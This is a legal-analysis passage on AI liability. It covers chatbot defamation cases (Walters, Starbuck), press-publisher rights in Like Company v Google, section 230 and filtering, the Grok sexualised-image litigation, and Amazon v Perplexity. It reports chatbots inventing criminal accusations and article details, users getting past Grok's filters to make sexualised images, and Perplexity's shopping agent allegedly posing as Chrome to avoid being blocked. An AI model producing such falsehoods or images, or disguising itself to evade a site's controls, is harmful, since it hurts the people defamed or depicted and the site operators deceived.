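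In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely said the group was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him before trial in May 2025 (*Walters v. OpenAI*).

The judge gave several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl quickly established that the accusation was untrue. Walters had also failed to show negligence, let alone actual malice, and had suffered no financial loss. The judge did not hold that someone other than OpenAI had made the statement.

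Warnings therefore helped OpenAI, whereas users' general caution did not help Google. One reason is that ChatGPT's warning concerned the document Riehl wanted it to summarise. Another is that the Georgia judge focused on a journalist who had the real complaint and disbelieved the output, while the Munich judges considered an average user who might read only the overview. The customer in the purchasing example resembles that average user and may cancel an order without checking anything, so a short notice about AI errors would protect the retailer less than the warnings protected OpenAI.

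The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over statements by Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. According to Claims Journal, he alleges that Bard falsely described him as a child rapist, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026. She recognised that the case could raise new questions about AI, but thought ordinary defamation law was enough to decide the motion. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain as unusually permissive, so the ruling is weak evidence of Starbuck's chances at trial.

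*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on how Starbuck hopes to prove actual malice. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own answers. Adams called the theory sensational but refused to rule out that the AI could examine its own programming before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory looks weak because Starbuck is asking the court to trust the chatbot's answers about its design while arguing that its answers contain made-up accusations of serious crimes. Internal documents or test results would be much better evidence.

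Reason also sets out a more conventional route to liability. If someone tells an AI company that its system keeps producing a specific false accusation, and it does nothing reasonable to stop it, the company may be acting knowingly or recklessly from then on. The supplier in the purchasing example would probably count as a private claimant, so it might be able to recover proven losses by showing that the company designed the system negligently, even if the supplier hadn't complained first.

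### An accurate summary of a false source

The Munich rule is hardest to apply when the overview accurately repeats a source that is wrong. If an assistant repeats a newspaper's false report of a fraud conviction, several of the court's reasons no longer apply. The software has not invented anything, the supplier can sue the newspaper, and comparing the answer with its source would not reveal the error. Only the first feature remains, that the system has put the claim into its own words.

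In the Munich case, Google argued that some of the claims in the overview came from online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified reminders and changes of name. The court said that reviews by unknown users did not show that the claims were true. Because the claims were seriously damaging, Google had to make their truth credible, and it had not done so. The court added that Google had adopted the claims by formulating statements that were not worded that way in the reviews.

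On a broad reading, any paraphrase makes the operator responsible for the truth of its source. The retailer or the model company would then have to show that a conviction it knew about only from a newspaper had taken place. On a narrower reading, the problem was that the overview turned scattered complaints into general statements about how the shop did business. A reviewer who writes that nobody answered the telephone is reporting one experience, while an overview that describes the company as unreachable makes a broader claim. The narrower reading fits better with the court's suggestion that Google compare its overviews with their sources, since the comparison would be pointless if an accurate summary did not help Google's defence. But the court asked Google to support the truth of the claims, which favours the broad reading.

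The wording of the answer should also matter. "Yes, the supplier has a fraud conviction" presents the accusation as an established fact. If the answer names the newspaper and gives the date of its report, an average user would be more likely to understand the claim as the newspaper's. Under the traditional common-law rule in England and Australia, however, someone who repeats a libel is generally liable as if they had made it, even if they name the source. A court there would first have to find that the AI company had published the answer, a question that *Metropolitan* and *Defteros* do not settle.

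A workable rule would separate the two kinds of error. An operator can check an answer against its sources without outside help, so holding it responsible for a mismatch from the start is reasonable. It usually cannot detect a newspaper's mistake until the supplier sends evidence, such as a certificate showing no convictions. After that, it should stop repeating the accusation, whether or not the newspaper corrects its article. The Munich court's comments on complaints suggest a similar approach, although the court did not have to rule on a faithful summary.

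## Like Company v Google and answers built from retrieved articles

A summary that stays close to its source avoids the kind of invented claim that made Google liable in Munich, but it may copy too much of the source's wording. *Like Company v Google* (case C-250/25) concerns answers that a chatbot builds from retrieved news articles. The Court of Justice must decide when such an answer infringes the publisher's rights and whether the chatbot company is responsible for the copy. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who also advised the Court in *Coyote System*, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and there appears to have been no judgment by early December.

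### An article about dolphins

Like Company runs free, ad-funded Hungarian news websites. In July 2023 one of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot Gemini, formerly called Bard, to summarize the article in Hungarian.

Gemini described a purpose-built pool at Tihany, a peninsula in the lake, that would be 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and hold 1,000 cubic metres. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these details were in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

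Like Company sued Google in Hungary, alleging that between June 2023 and May 2024 Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and reproduced them in answers. The claim relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, not on copyright in the articles. This right lets publishers control how online services copy their publications or make them available to the public. It does not cover links, "individual words or very short extracts", or private and non-commercial use by individual readers.

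Training might have left traces of the article in Gemini's weights, or software might have fetched the page when the user asked. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer questions. This fits the circumstances, since the user named a website and a particular article, and Gemini collects information through Google Search, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). An early commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, also suggests, based on the timing, that Gemini retrieved the article live.

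Accounts differ on what the answer contained. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), an article funded by Google, describes the answer as an accurate summary of the key information, but Google told the Hungarian court that most of it was hallucination.

Szpunar found no evidence of training, so he advised the Court to reject the two questions about it as hypothetical. He also took the provisional view that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The exception applies only if the developer has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out.

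Before the opinion appeared, the European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, urged the Court to be cautious. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, it warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators share fairly in the revenue. Szpunar's advice to leave training aside partly addresses this concern. But a strict ruling on retrieval could also favour large companies, because they can most easily afford licences for current news.

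### Copies made on the way to an answer

Retrieval can create copies of an article that the user never sees, either on a server or in the model's input. Google argued that, if it had copied anything, the EU exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining would apply.

Szpunar accepted that retrieval is an online use of an article and can involve technical copies, but he thought those copies legally relevant only in some circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), gives two factors. The first is whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing an effective technical measure such as a paywall. The second is whether the answer reuses the article's expression or only reports its facts. Rijo reads these as alternatives, so that either unlawful access or reuse of expression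 can bring the use within the publisher's right.

On that reading, a chatbot that gets around a paywall can infringe even if its answer contains only facts. If the article is open, the company may make the same technical copies as long as the answer does not take too much of the article's wording. The legality of retrieving an open article therefore seems to depend on what the model writes afterwards.

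This causes a problem when different companies perform the two steps. In the purchasing example, the search firm sends extracts from a newspaper to a model that another company runs. The search firm can respect the newspaper's paywall, but it cannot know whether the model will summarise the extracts in new words or repeat three paragraphs. It would be harsh to make the search firm's copy unlawful because of another company's output. Szpunar did not have to address this, because Google supplied both the search and the chatbot.

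It is also uncertain which barriers count as effective technical measures against retrieval. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which asks automated programs not to collect certain pages. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar accepts such a file as a way to opt out of training. But a program can ignore the file, so it is harder to call it an effective measure against retrieval. A publisher has a stronger claim if its server refuses connections from known bots and a company disguises its bot to get in.

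### Whether an open website implies consent

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. A Nevada court had accepted a similar argument about cached pages in *Field v. Google*, where the author knew how to prevent the copying and chose not to.

Szpunar rejected the argument. Google uses the same bots to collect pages for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also harm how it appears in search results. Leaving a site open may therefore show only that the publisher wants people to find it. Like Company had said that it agreed to appear in search engines but not to any wider use.

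Szpunar took a consistent position on 19 November in *Streamz*, a case about Belgian rules on paying publishers and artists. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he considered that an online service's reuse of an article the publisher has already put online is a separate act covered by the publisher's right. He also considered that the publisher must remain free to refuse permission or to give it without charge.

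Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, thinks Szpunar overlooked what follows from the shared bots. Szpunar writes that publishers have a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can use another publisher's article. He counts 34 statements about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. Five competition authorities have examined the market since 2020, but Szpunar cites none of them.

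The criticism is convincing for a website like balatonkornyeke.hu, which has no paywall and depends on visits. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reported that such publishers are already losing traffic as chatbot summaries replace linked search results. A newspaper with paying subscribers and exclusive reporting is better placed, although other sites can repeat its facts once it has published them. Schrepel accepts that a statement is not wrong just because it has no source. His objection weakens Szpunar's claim that his own reading treats both sides fairly, but it does not change what the publishers' right covers.

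### How much of an article an answer can use

The publishers' right protects how an article expresses the news, but anyone may report the facts. Under Szpunar's test, an answer reproduces an article if it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

An answer that gives every fact in new words may also spare the user a visit to the website, but it does not infringe. Publishers would still suffer much of the loss they complain about, since people often read a short news report only for the facts. The test could also allow fairly long quotations, because a paragraph copied from a long investigation is recognisable but may leave readers wanting the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which exempts only "very short extracts". The judges could reasonably set a lower threshold for text that a chatbot copies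 word for word.

Paraphrasing does not always avoid infringement either. An American judge took a similar view in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, which fourteen news publishers brought in New York in February 2025 against a company that supplies language models to businesses. The publishers complained about word-for-word copies and about "substitutive summaries", which they said followed their articles so closely that readers could skip them. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim over the summaries because she thought the publishers had plausibly alleged that some summaries took the style and structure of the articles as well as the facts. But American law treats the effect on the market for the original mainly as part of the fair use defence, whereas Szpunar makes it part of the test for infringement.

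In the purchasing example, the three copied paragraphs would be recognisable. A customer who only wants to know whether the supplier is reliable may not need the rest of the investigation. A sentence saying that the newspaper had reported a fraud conviction would probably be free to use.

Copyright and defamation law therefore give the companies conflicting incentives, because staying close to the source reduces the risk of a false accusation but increases the risk of copying. Gemini's invented pool made its answer less like the article, which helped Google in this case. In Munich, Google lost mainly because of the invented connection in the AI Overviews. Software that compares answers with their sources would have to check for both unsupported claims and borrowed wording.

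Szpunar applied a further condition to the right of making available to the public. A chatbot generally infringes that right when its answers to questions about an article *systematically* contain recognisable expression from the article. One close copy shown to one user may therefore be a reproduction without making the article available to the public.

Google had objected that its answers do not reach a "new public", because anyone on the internet can already read the article. Under Szpunar's test, the answers could still infringe. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an academic paper on the case, had also argued that AI answers can count as communication to the public, especially when a company offers them through a public interface.

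The word "systematically" will make this claim hard to prove. A model can phrase its answer differently each time, so a publisher would need to repeat the question many times and keep the results. A semantic cache could make the proof easier, because if the retailer's cache holds an answer containing the three paragraphs, every customer who asks about that supplier may receive them.

Like Company presented one example, which Szpunar thought probably did not meet his test. The company could therefore lose even if the Court of Justice accepts its legal arguments. The Hungarian court will decide the case after the Court of Justice has answered its questions.

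### Whether the user or the company makes the copy

The Hungarian court also asked whether the chatbot company, rather than the user, reproduces an article when the user's instruction quotes or refers to it. The answer matters especially for the press publishers' right. That right does not cover private use by individuals, so the publisher may have nobody to sue if the user makes the copy.

Under Szpunar's proposal, the company is responsible if these uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Cornelißen explains these measures as the precautions one can expect from a careful operator. He notes that Szpunar does not specify them in his opinion, and suggests instructions to the model not to quote, limits on the length of borrowed passages, and comparison with the original.

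The second ground resembles the copyright test for platforms in *YouTube and Cyando*, but it fits a chatbot less well. Someone who uploads a film to a video platform has clearly acted, and the platform's precautions help to show whether it shares responsibility. A person who asks Gemini for a summary uploads nothing. If Google takes good precautions and Gemini still copies an article, Szpunar's test suggests that Google is not responsible. But it seems odd to say that the user copied the article, so there might be nobody responsible for some infringing copies.

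There is a practical case for accepting this result, because no company can predict every sentence its model will write and the test gives companies a reason to prevent copying. However, a publisher has to investigate the company's precautions, which it cannot see from outside, before it knows whether it has a claim.

The scope of the first ground is uncertain. Every chatbot that retrieves news uses articles as part of its business, so a broad reading would make every company that runs one responsible, whatever precautions it took. A narrower reading would cover only companies whose product depends on replacing the articles with close copies. The opinion fits the narrower reading better. According to Schrepel, Szpunar wrote that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures, which would hardly be relevant if running a news chatbot were enough to make a company responsible.

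Perplexity, which sells an "answer engine" built on web search, could have more trouble even under the narrower reading. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued it in New York in October 2024 (*Dow Jones v. Perplexity*). They alleged that Perplexity copied their articles into its retrieval index and repeated them in answers, and they cited its invitation to users to "Skip the Links". That slogan would make it hard for Perplexity to argue that its answers replace articles only by accident. In August 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that ruling concerned only where the publishers could sue.

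Munich Regional Court I addressed responsibility more firmly in *GEMA v OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data, ran the models, and was responsible for their design and for the lyrics they had memorised. The judgment was open to appeal.

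Part of this reasoning does not apply to retrieval. The lyrics were in the model because OpenAI had trained it on them, whereas a retrieval system fetches an article to answer a particular question. But the company still runs the model that turns the article into an answer, and it has usually decided how the system searches and what it may quote. The Munich court also did not make OpenAI's responsibility depend on whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. The court's approach is simpler for publishers than Szpunar's, but harsher on a company that has done its best to prevent copying.

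According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer told the Court at the hearing that the model "constructs text probabilistically" and does not retrieve stored passages. He accepted that such systems cannot completely rule out repeating existing text. This argument may explain how an output comes to match an existing text, but it does little to establish who is responsible for the match. It is also incomplete when the system uses retrieval, because other software has already put the article into the model's input.

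The prompt's wording gives Google a better argument. Bonadio stresses that the prompt asked for a summary of one specific publication, not just for information about the singer. He also says Like Company typed the prompt itself, but Rijo, citing the opinion, describes the user as unknown. Under the American volitional conduct test, a court might compare a user who names an article to the Cablevision customer who ordered a particular programme.

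But the user asked for a summary, and a summary need not repeat the article's wording. TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU* describes what happened when Guadamuz tried the same prompt in several chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini summarised the article, while Claude, Perplexity and DeepSeek did not. ChatGPT's answer was 215 words long, compared with 579 for the original article. The test was informal, but it shows that the prompt alone did not determine what a user received. The companies' choices about search and output had a large effect.

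A user has a greater role when they paste a whole article into a chatbot and ask for a light edit, because they supply both the text and the instruction, and the company retrieves nothing. Google mentioned a similar situation in its defence. Even the reasoning in *GEMA* would be a less clear basis for holding the company responsible in that case, because the copied words would not come from its training data.

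In *Cohere*, the publishers alleged both that Cohere infringed directly and that it was responsible for infringements by its users. McMahon let both claims continue. The Supreme Court later narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*, so the direct infringement claim now matters more.

Szpunar's two grounds are harder to apply if several companies produce the answer. The retailer in the purchasing example sells machines, so reusing news is not inherent in its business, although it may be inherent in the search firm's. The companies can also take different precautions. The search firm can keep its bots out of closed pages, while the orchestrator firm can compare the finished answer with the extracts and shorten long quotations. The retailer may only be able to switch such a check on. If courts consider the measures each company could have taken, the newspaper might have a claim against the search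 firm for bypassing its paywall and against the orchestrator firm or the retailer for the copied paragraphs.

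## Whether filtering makes a provider responsible

Under the test Szpunar proposed in *Like Company*, effective measures against copying help a chatbot company avoid responsibility for the copies that remain. A New York court once reasoned, by contrast, that because an online service screened its users' messages, it was responsible for one it had missed.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of a news database sued CompuServe, an online service, over statements in a newsletter it carried. A federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe. As quoted by the Digital Media Law Project, the court compared CompuServe to "a public library, book store, or newsstand", which cannot feasibly examine every publication it carries. According to Internet Library, such a distributor is liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the defamatory statements, and the plaintiffs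 had no evidence that CompuServe did.

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) concerned messages on Prodigy's "Money Talk" board that accused a securities firm of fraud. Prodigy had content guidelines, a program that screened out offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who enforced the rules, as the Digital Media Law Project describes. It had also likened itself to a newspaper in press articles, according to the opinion reproduced by Issues in Internet Law. Justice Stuart Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher, even though, as Internet Library notes, its screening was far from comprehensive. The ruling settled only Prodigy's status, so the firm still had to prove its claim. (Its founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

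After these rulings, a service that screened some messages risked liability for all of them, while one that screened none risked liability only for messages it had reason to know about. The easiest way to reduce the legal risk was therefore to stop screening. A service that kept screening risked liability even for messages its filter was not designed to catch. Prodigy's program, for example, searched for offensive words and would have passed a politely worded accusation of fraud.

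CompuServe had hired another company to run the forum that carried the newsletter, and the contract let that company edit and delete the forum's contents. Quartz (2026), which retells the contrast in discussing AI chatbots, therefore oversimplifies when it says CompuServe made no attempt to moderate. The two services differed partly in who did the moderating, which also varies between AI systems.

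### Section 230(c)(2), clause by clause

Congress passed section 230 the following year, partly to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. Under section 230(c)(1), the immunity for other people's information, a court can no longer treat a service as the publisher of a user's message that its filter missed, which was the danger Prodigy had faced. Section 230(c)(2) deals with complaints about what a service blocks.

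Clause (A), in the official text on govinfo, protects "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" certain material, including material that is obscene, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable". The test is what the service "considers" objectionable, so the service does not have to convince a court to agree. It may also remove speech that the Constitution would stop the government from banning.

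Clause (B) protects those who give others "the technical means to restrict access", such as the maker of a parental filter. It does not mention good faith. The clause mistakenly refers to material described in "paragraph (1)", which describes none. A codifier's note quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that Congress meant clause (A). The filter firm in the purchasing example could rely on clause (B) if it qualifies as a provider of an interactive computer service.

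Neither clause requires the blocked material to come from someone else. A company that blocks its own model's answer could therefore invoke clause (A), even where (c)(1) would not protect the company if it released that answer. In other respects (c)(2) is narrower than (c)(1). The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that (c)(2) covers only good-faith takedowns, while courts have applied (c)(1) to a publisher's decisions generally.

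*Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) set a limit on what counts as "otherwise objectionable" under section 230(c)(2). Both companies sold security software. Malwarebytes' program began flagging Enigma's products as potentially unwanted and blocking them, and Enigma alleged that the aim was to harm a competitor. The Ninth Circuit held, 2–1, that the section does not protect blocking for anticompetitive reasons. It did not confine the phrase to sexual or violent material, so a security firm can still block software it believes is harmful.

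The dissenting judge thought the statute's wording was broad enough to protect Malwarebytes. The objection has some force, because clause (B) does not require good faith and the majority made motive relevant anyway. But on the dissent's reading, a company could escape liability for disabling a rival's product simply by calling it objectionable. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit added that calling Enigma's software "malicious" and a "threat" could be a false factual claim, so a filter's label can create liability separately from the blocking.

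*Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) applied section 230 to moderation by AI. Jeremy Ryan, an artist who sold digital tokens, sued after X suspended his accounts. He argued that the immunity does not apply when a company uses generative AI to moderate. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024). In the same litigation, the court held that section 230(c)(1) barred Ryan's contract claim because X had acted as a publisher in suspending him, according to *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* on Eric Goldman's blog. *Ryan* is only a trial court decision, and because it concerned software that removed a person's account, it gives little guidance on software that changes what a person wrote. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between *Ryan* and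 *Bouck*, where Meta's tool had allegedly added text to advertisements.

### The European rule and its limits

Article 7 of the Digital Services Act is the nearest European equivalent. A provider does not lose the liability exemptions for conduits, caches and hosts "solely because" it voluntarily looks for and removes illegal content, if it acts in good faith and diligently. The same applies to measures that the law requires. Under Recital 26, a diligent provider acts objectively and proportionately, and guards against removing lawful content.

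The article covers only illegal content, so a company that screens out lawful but unpleasant material cannot rely on it. A host still knows about whatever its search finds, and has a duty to act on that knowledge. Unlike section 230(c)(2), the article does not protect a company against claims from users whose lawful posts it removed. Most importantly, it only preserves an exemption that the company already had, so it does not help a chatbot company with sentences that its own model wrote.

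The protection may not cover a review done for purposes other than finding illegal content. In *AGCOM*, Google gained its knowledge of YouTube channels by reviewing them to decide who could share revenue. A company that uses one filter for both purposes may struggle to show that Article 7 applies.

### Four kinds of filter

Blocking a request comes closest to protected moderation. If the customer asks whether the supplier is a fraudster and the assistant refuses to answer, nobody has published an accusation. The customer might complain that they lost a useful warning, but clause (A) should bar that claim if the retailer acted in good faith. The refusal still needs careful wording, because "I can't discuss companies involved in crime" is the retailer's own statement, like Malwarebytes' label.

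Excluding a source from retrieval has more mixed legal consequences. American law will usually protect the decision against a claim by the excluded website, as it resembles Ryan's suspension. *Enigma* would weaken a defence under (c)(2) if the search firm had excluded a competitor to win that competitor's customers, though the firm might still invoke (c)(1). The supplier is affected by the pages the model can still read, which may produce a damaging answer if the filter drops every page reporting an acquittal. An American court could treat that selection as editorial, but a European court might treat it as control, as Szpunar did when Coyote's software removed unconfirmed reports. Article 7 would help the firm only if it was screening for illegal content.

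A filter that blocks a finished answer acts on text the model has already written. The company behind the model is probably the author of that text with or without a filter, so it has no immunity to lose by adding one. Filtering would increase its liability, as it did Prodigy's, only if a court treated passing the filter as approval. Judge Seeborg came close to this in *Bouck* when he inferred that Meta may have had knowledge because the advertisements had passed review. When a filter looks for threats, letting a sentence through doesn't mean the provider endorsed it, so a court should ask what the filter could detect.

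A provider that rewrites an answer can become its author, depending on what changes. EFF summarises an earlier case in which AOL worked with outside suppliers to correct errors in the stock prices they provided, and the court held that AOL had not created the information. A filter that removes a private telephone number should likewise leave the original writer responsible for the rest. This is different if the filter changes or creates an accusation.

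Suppose the retailer doesn't want its assistant to say whether anyone is guilty, so it sets the filter to delete "convicted" and "acquitted". The register returns "Fraud charge, 2021. Acquitted." and the customer reads "Fraud charge, 2021." Every remaining word is true, but the entry now suggests that the supplier may be guilty. The same rule helps suppliers who were convicted and harms those who were acquitted. This is close to *Henderson*, where Public Data allegedly removed the outcomes of criminal charges, and to Kozinski's example of the editor who deletes "not".

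The retailer could argue that it merely restricted access to a word it considered objectionable, which clause (A) permits. That argument fits the clause's wording better than its purpose. The supplier's claim is about the misleading sentence that the retailer published after the deletion, not about customers being unable to see "acquitted". If clause (A) protected that sentence, anyone could defame a person by selectively removing words from an accurate report.

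The filter's position also affects which evidence a court needs. If the filter deletes the word before the text reaches the model, the summary can be faithful to the model's input and still mislead the customer. Comparing the two would not reveal the deletion, so a court would need the original register entry. Clause (B) may protect the filter firm for supplying a general deletion tool, since the retailer chose the words. The firm would be more exposed to liability if it had supplied the word list itself.

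### Grok and the absence of effective filters

The proceedings over Grok's sexualised images concern the opposite failure. Around 29 December 2025, X began letting users use Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit pictures posted on the network. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced technical limits five days later.

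Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, obtained a court order against xAI and X. It relied on the GDPR for images of real people and on Dutch tort law for child abuse images, which may depict people who do not exist. The companies agreed that Grok should produce neither and said that their safeguards, including filters on users' requests, prevented it. In its *Interim Judgement* (2026) of 26 March, the Amsterdam District Court found that claim hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody can technically guarantee complete compliance. Offlimits had also got Grok to produce a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man on 9 March, seven weeks after xAI said it had tightened the safeguards.

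*The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that the court held that xAI and X must prevent unlawful outputs even though users write the prompts. The court banned both kinds of image and barred X from offering Grok while the problem continued, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. The duty to prevent unlawful outputs is stricter than a duty to take reasonable precautions. The companies had to show that their filters worked, and one test that got past the filters helped create enough doubt for an interim order.

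The regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January into whether X assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to prevent it. The case was still open in October, with no provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

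The standalone Grok service is mostly outside that law. Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another through the service. Searching several websites can therefore bring a chatbot within the Act, although the risk of an abusive image may be the same without the search.

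The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The investigation had produced no outcome by early December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of the existing ones.

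In the United States, several governments are suing under consumer protection law. The City of Baltimore (2026) alleges that the companies' published rules against such images were deceptive because Grok itself broke them. Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November over similar assurances. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an unconscionable trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Penalties can reach $25,000 per wilful violation in Oregon and $2,500 in Virginia. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replied that users had deliberately circumvented its safeguards and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The courts have not yet decided these claims.

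Suing over a company's safety promises is a natural way to avoid section 230, because the promises are the company's own statements. But this approach could reward companies for promising less. Prodigy's boasts about editorial control helped persuade a court to treat it as a publisher, and assurances about Grok's filters now support claims of deception. Oregon's second theory avoids this problem because it would apply even if the companies had made no promises.

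Minnesota has instead regulated the tool directly, with a ban on AI nudification that took effect on 1 August. xAI sued to block the law, arguing, according to Gizmodo, that it would apply to images of swimwear and shirtless men, and to satire such as an image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm it needed, and did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

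### Whether the two pressures conflict

The best argument for reconciling the two kinds of liability is that they depend on different facts. The first depends on whether the company wrote the content or kept a neutral role, and the second on whether it should have filtered the content as a precaution. A court can therefore ignore an ordinary blocking filter when it decides the first question and examine the filter's quality when it decides the second. Article 7 already allows this, because it protects measures that the law requires as well as voluntary ones. The conflict is smallest for a company whose model writes the answer, since it has little immunity to lose by filtering it.

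The best argument against holding the provider responsible is that the same filter provides evidence for two claims. A claimant may argue that the company has control because it can inspect and stop content, and every failure suggests that a better filter was possible. A company facing heavy penalties will then block too much. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. In the purchasing example, the safest filter would suppress every mention of fraud, including news of an acquittal.

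The first argument is much more convincing if the law requires reasonable precautions than if it requires a filter that never fails. The type of harm also matters. Software can often detect a sexualised image of a person from the image and the request, and a company has little legitimate reason to produce one without that person's consent. But software cannot determine from the sentence "the supplier has a fraud conviction" whether the conviction exists. The Grok cases therefore support a duty to block such images more strongly than a duty to block every false accusation, which would require a reliable record to check each accusation against.

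## Amazon v Perplexity and agents that act on other companies' sites

An AI system can cause harm by logging in to an account or placing an order, even if it says nothing false and copies no one's words. The legal question is then whose act it was. The leading American case is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which news publishers are also suing over copied articles. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when Perplexity's software shops on Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, is probably the one accessing Amazon's computers.

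### How Comet shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet, like most browsers, runs on the user's computer. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a coffee grinder on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to a passage of the ruling in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The browser then carries out the instructions, so the requests reach Amazon from the user's computer even though Perplexity's servers plan the steps.

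The Assistant works inside the user's Amazon account. Perplexity says login details stay on the user's device, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. An earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro", instead bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. Amazon objected in November 2024 and says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms.

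Amazon noticed Comet shopping in its store in August 2025. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to give the Assistant an identifying user-agent string, the short text that shows a website which software is visiting. That string would have allowed Amazon to recognise and block the Assistant. Mogin Law's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that Amazon also alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

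### Amazon's claims and the March injunction

On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop its agents from covertly entering the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued days later under a California statute and the similar federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and also lets some victims sue. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI*, 2025). Perplexity replied that the only relevant access was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026).

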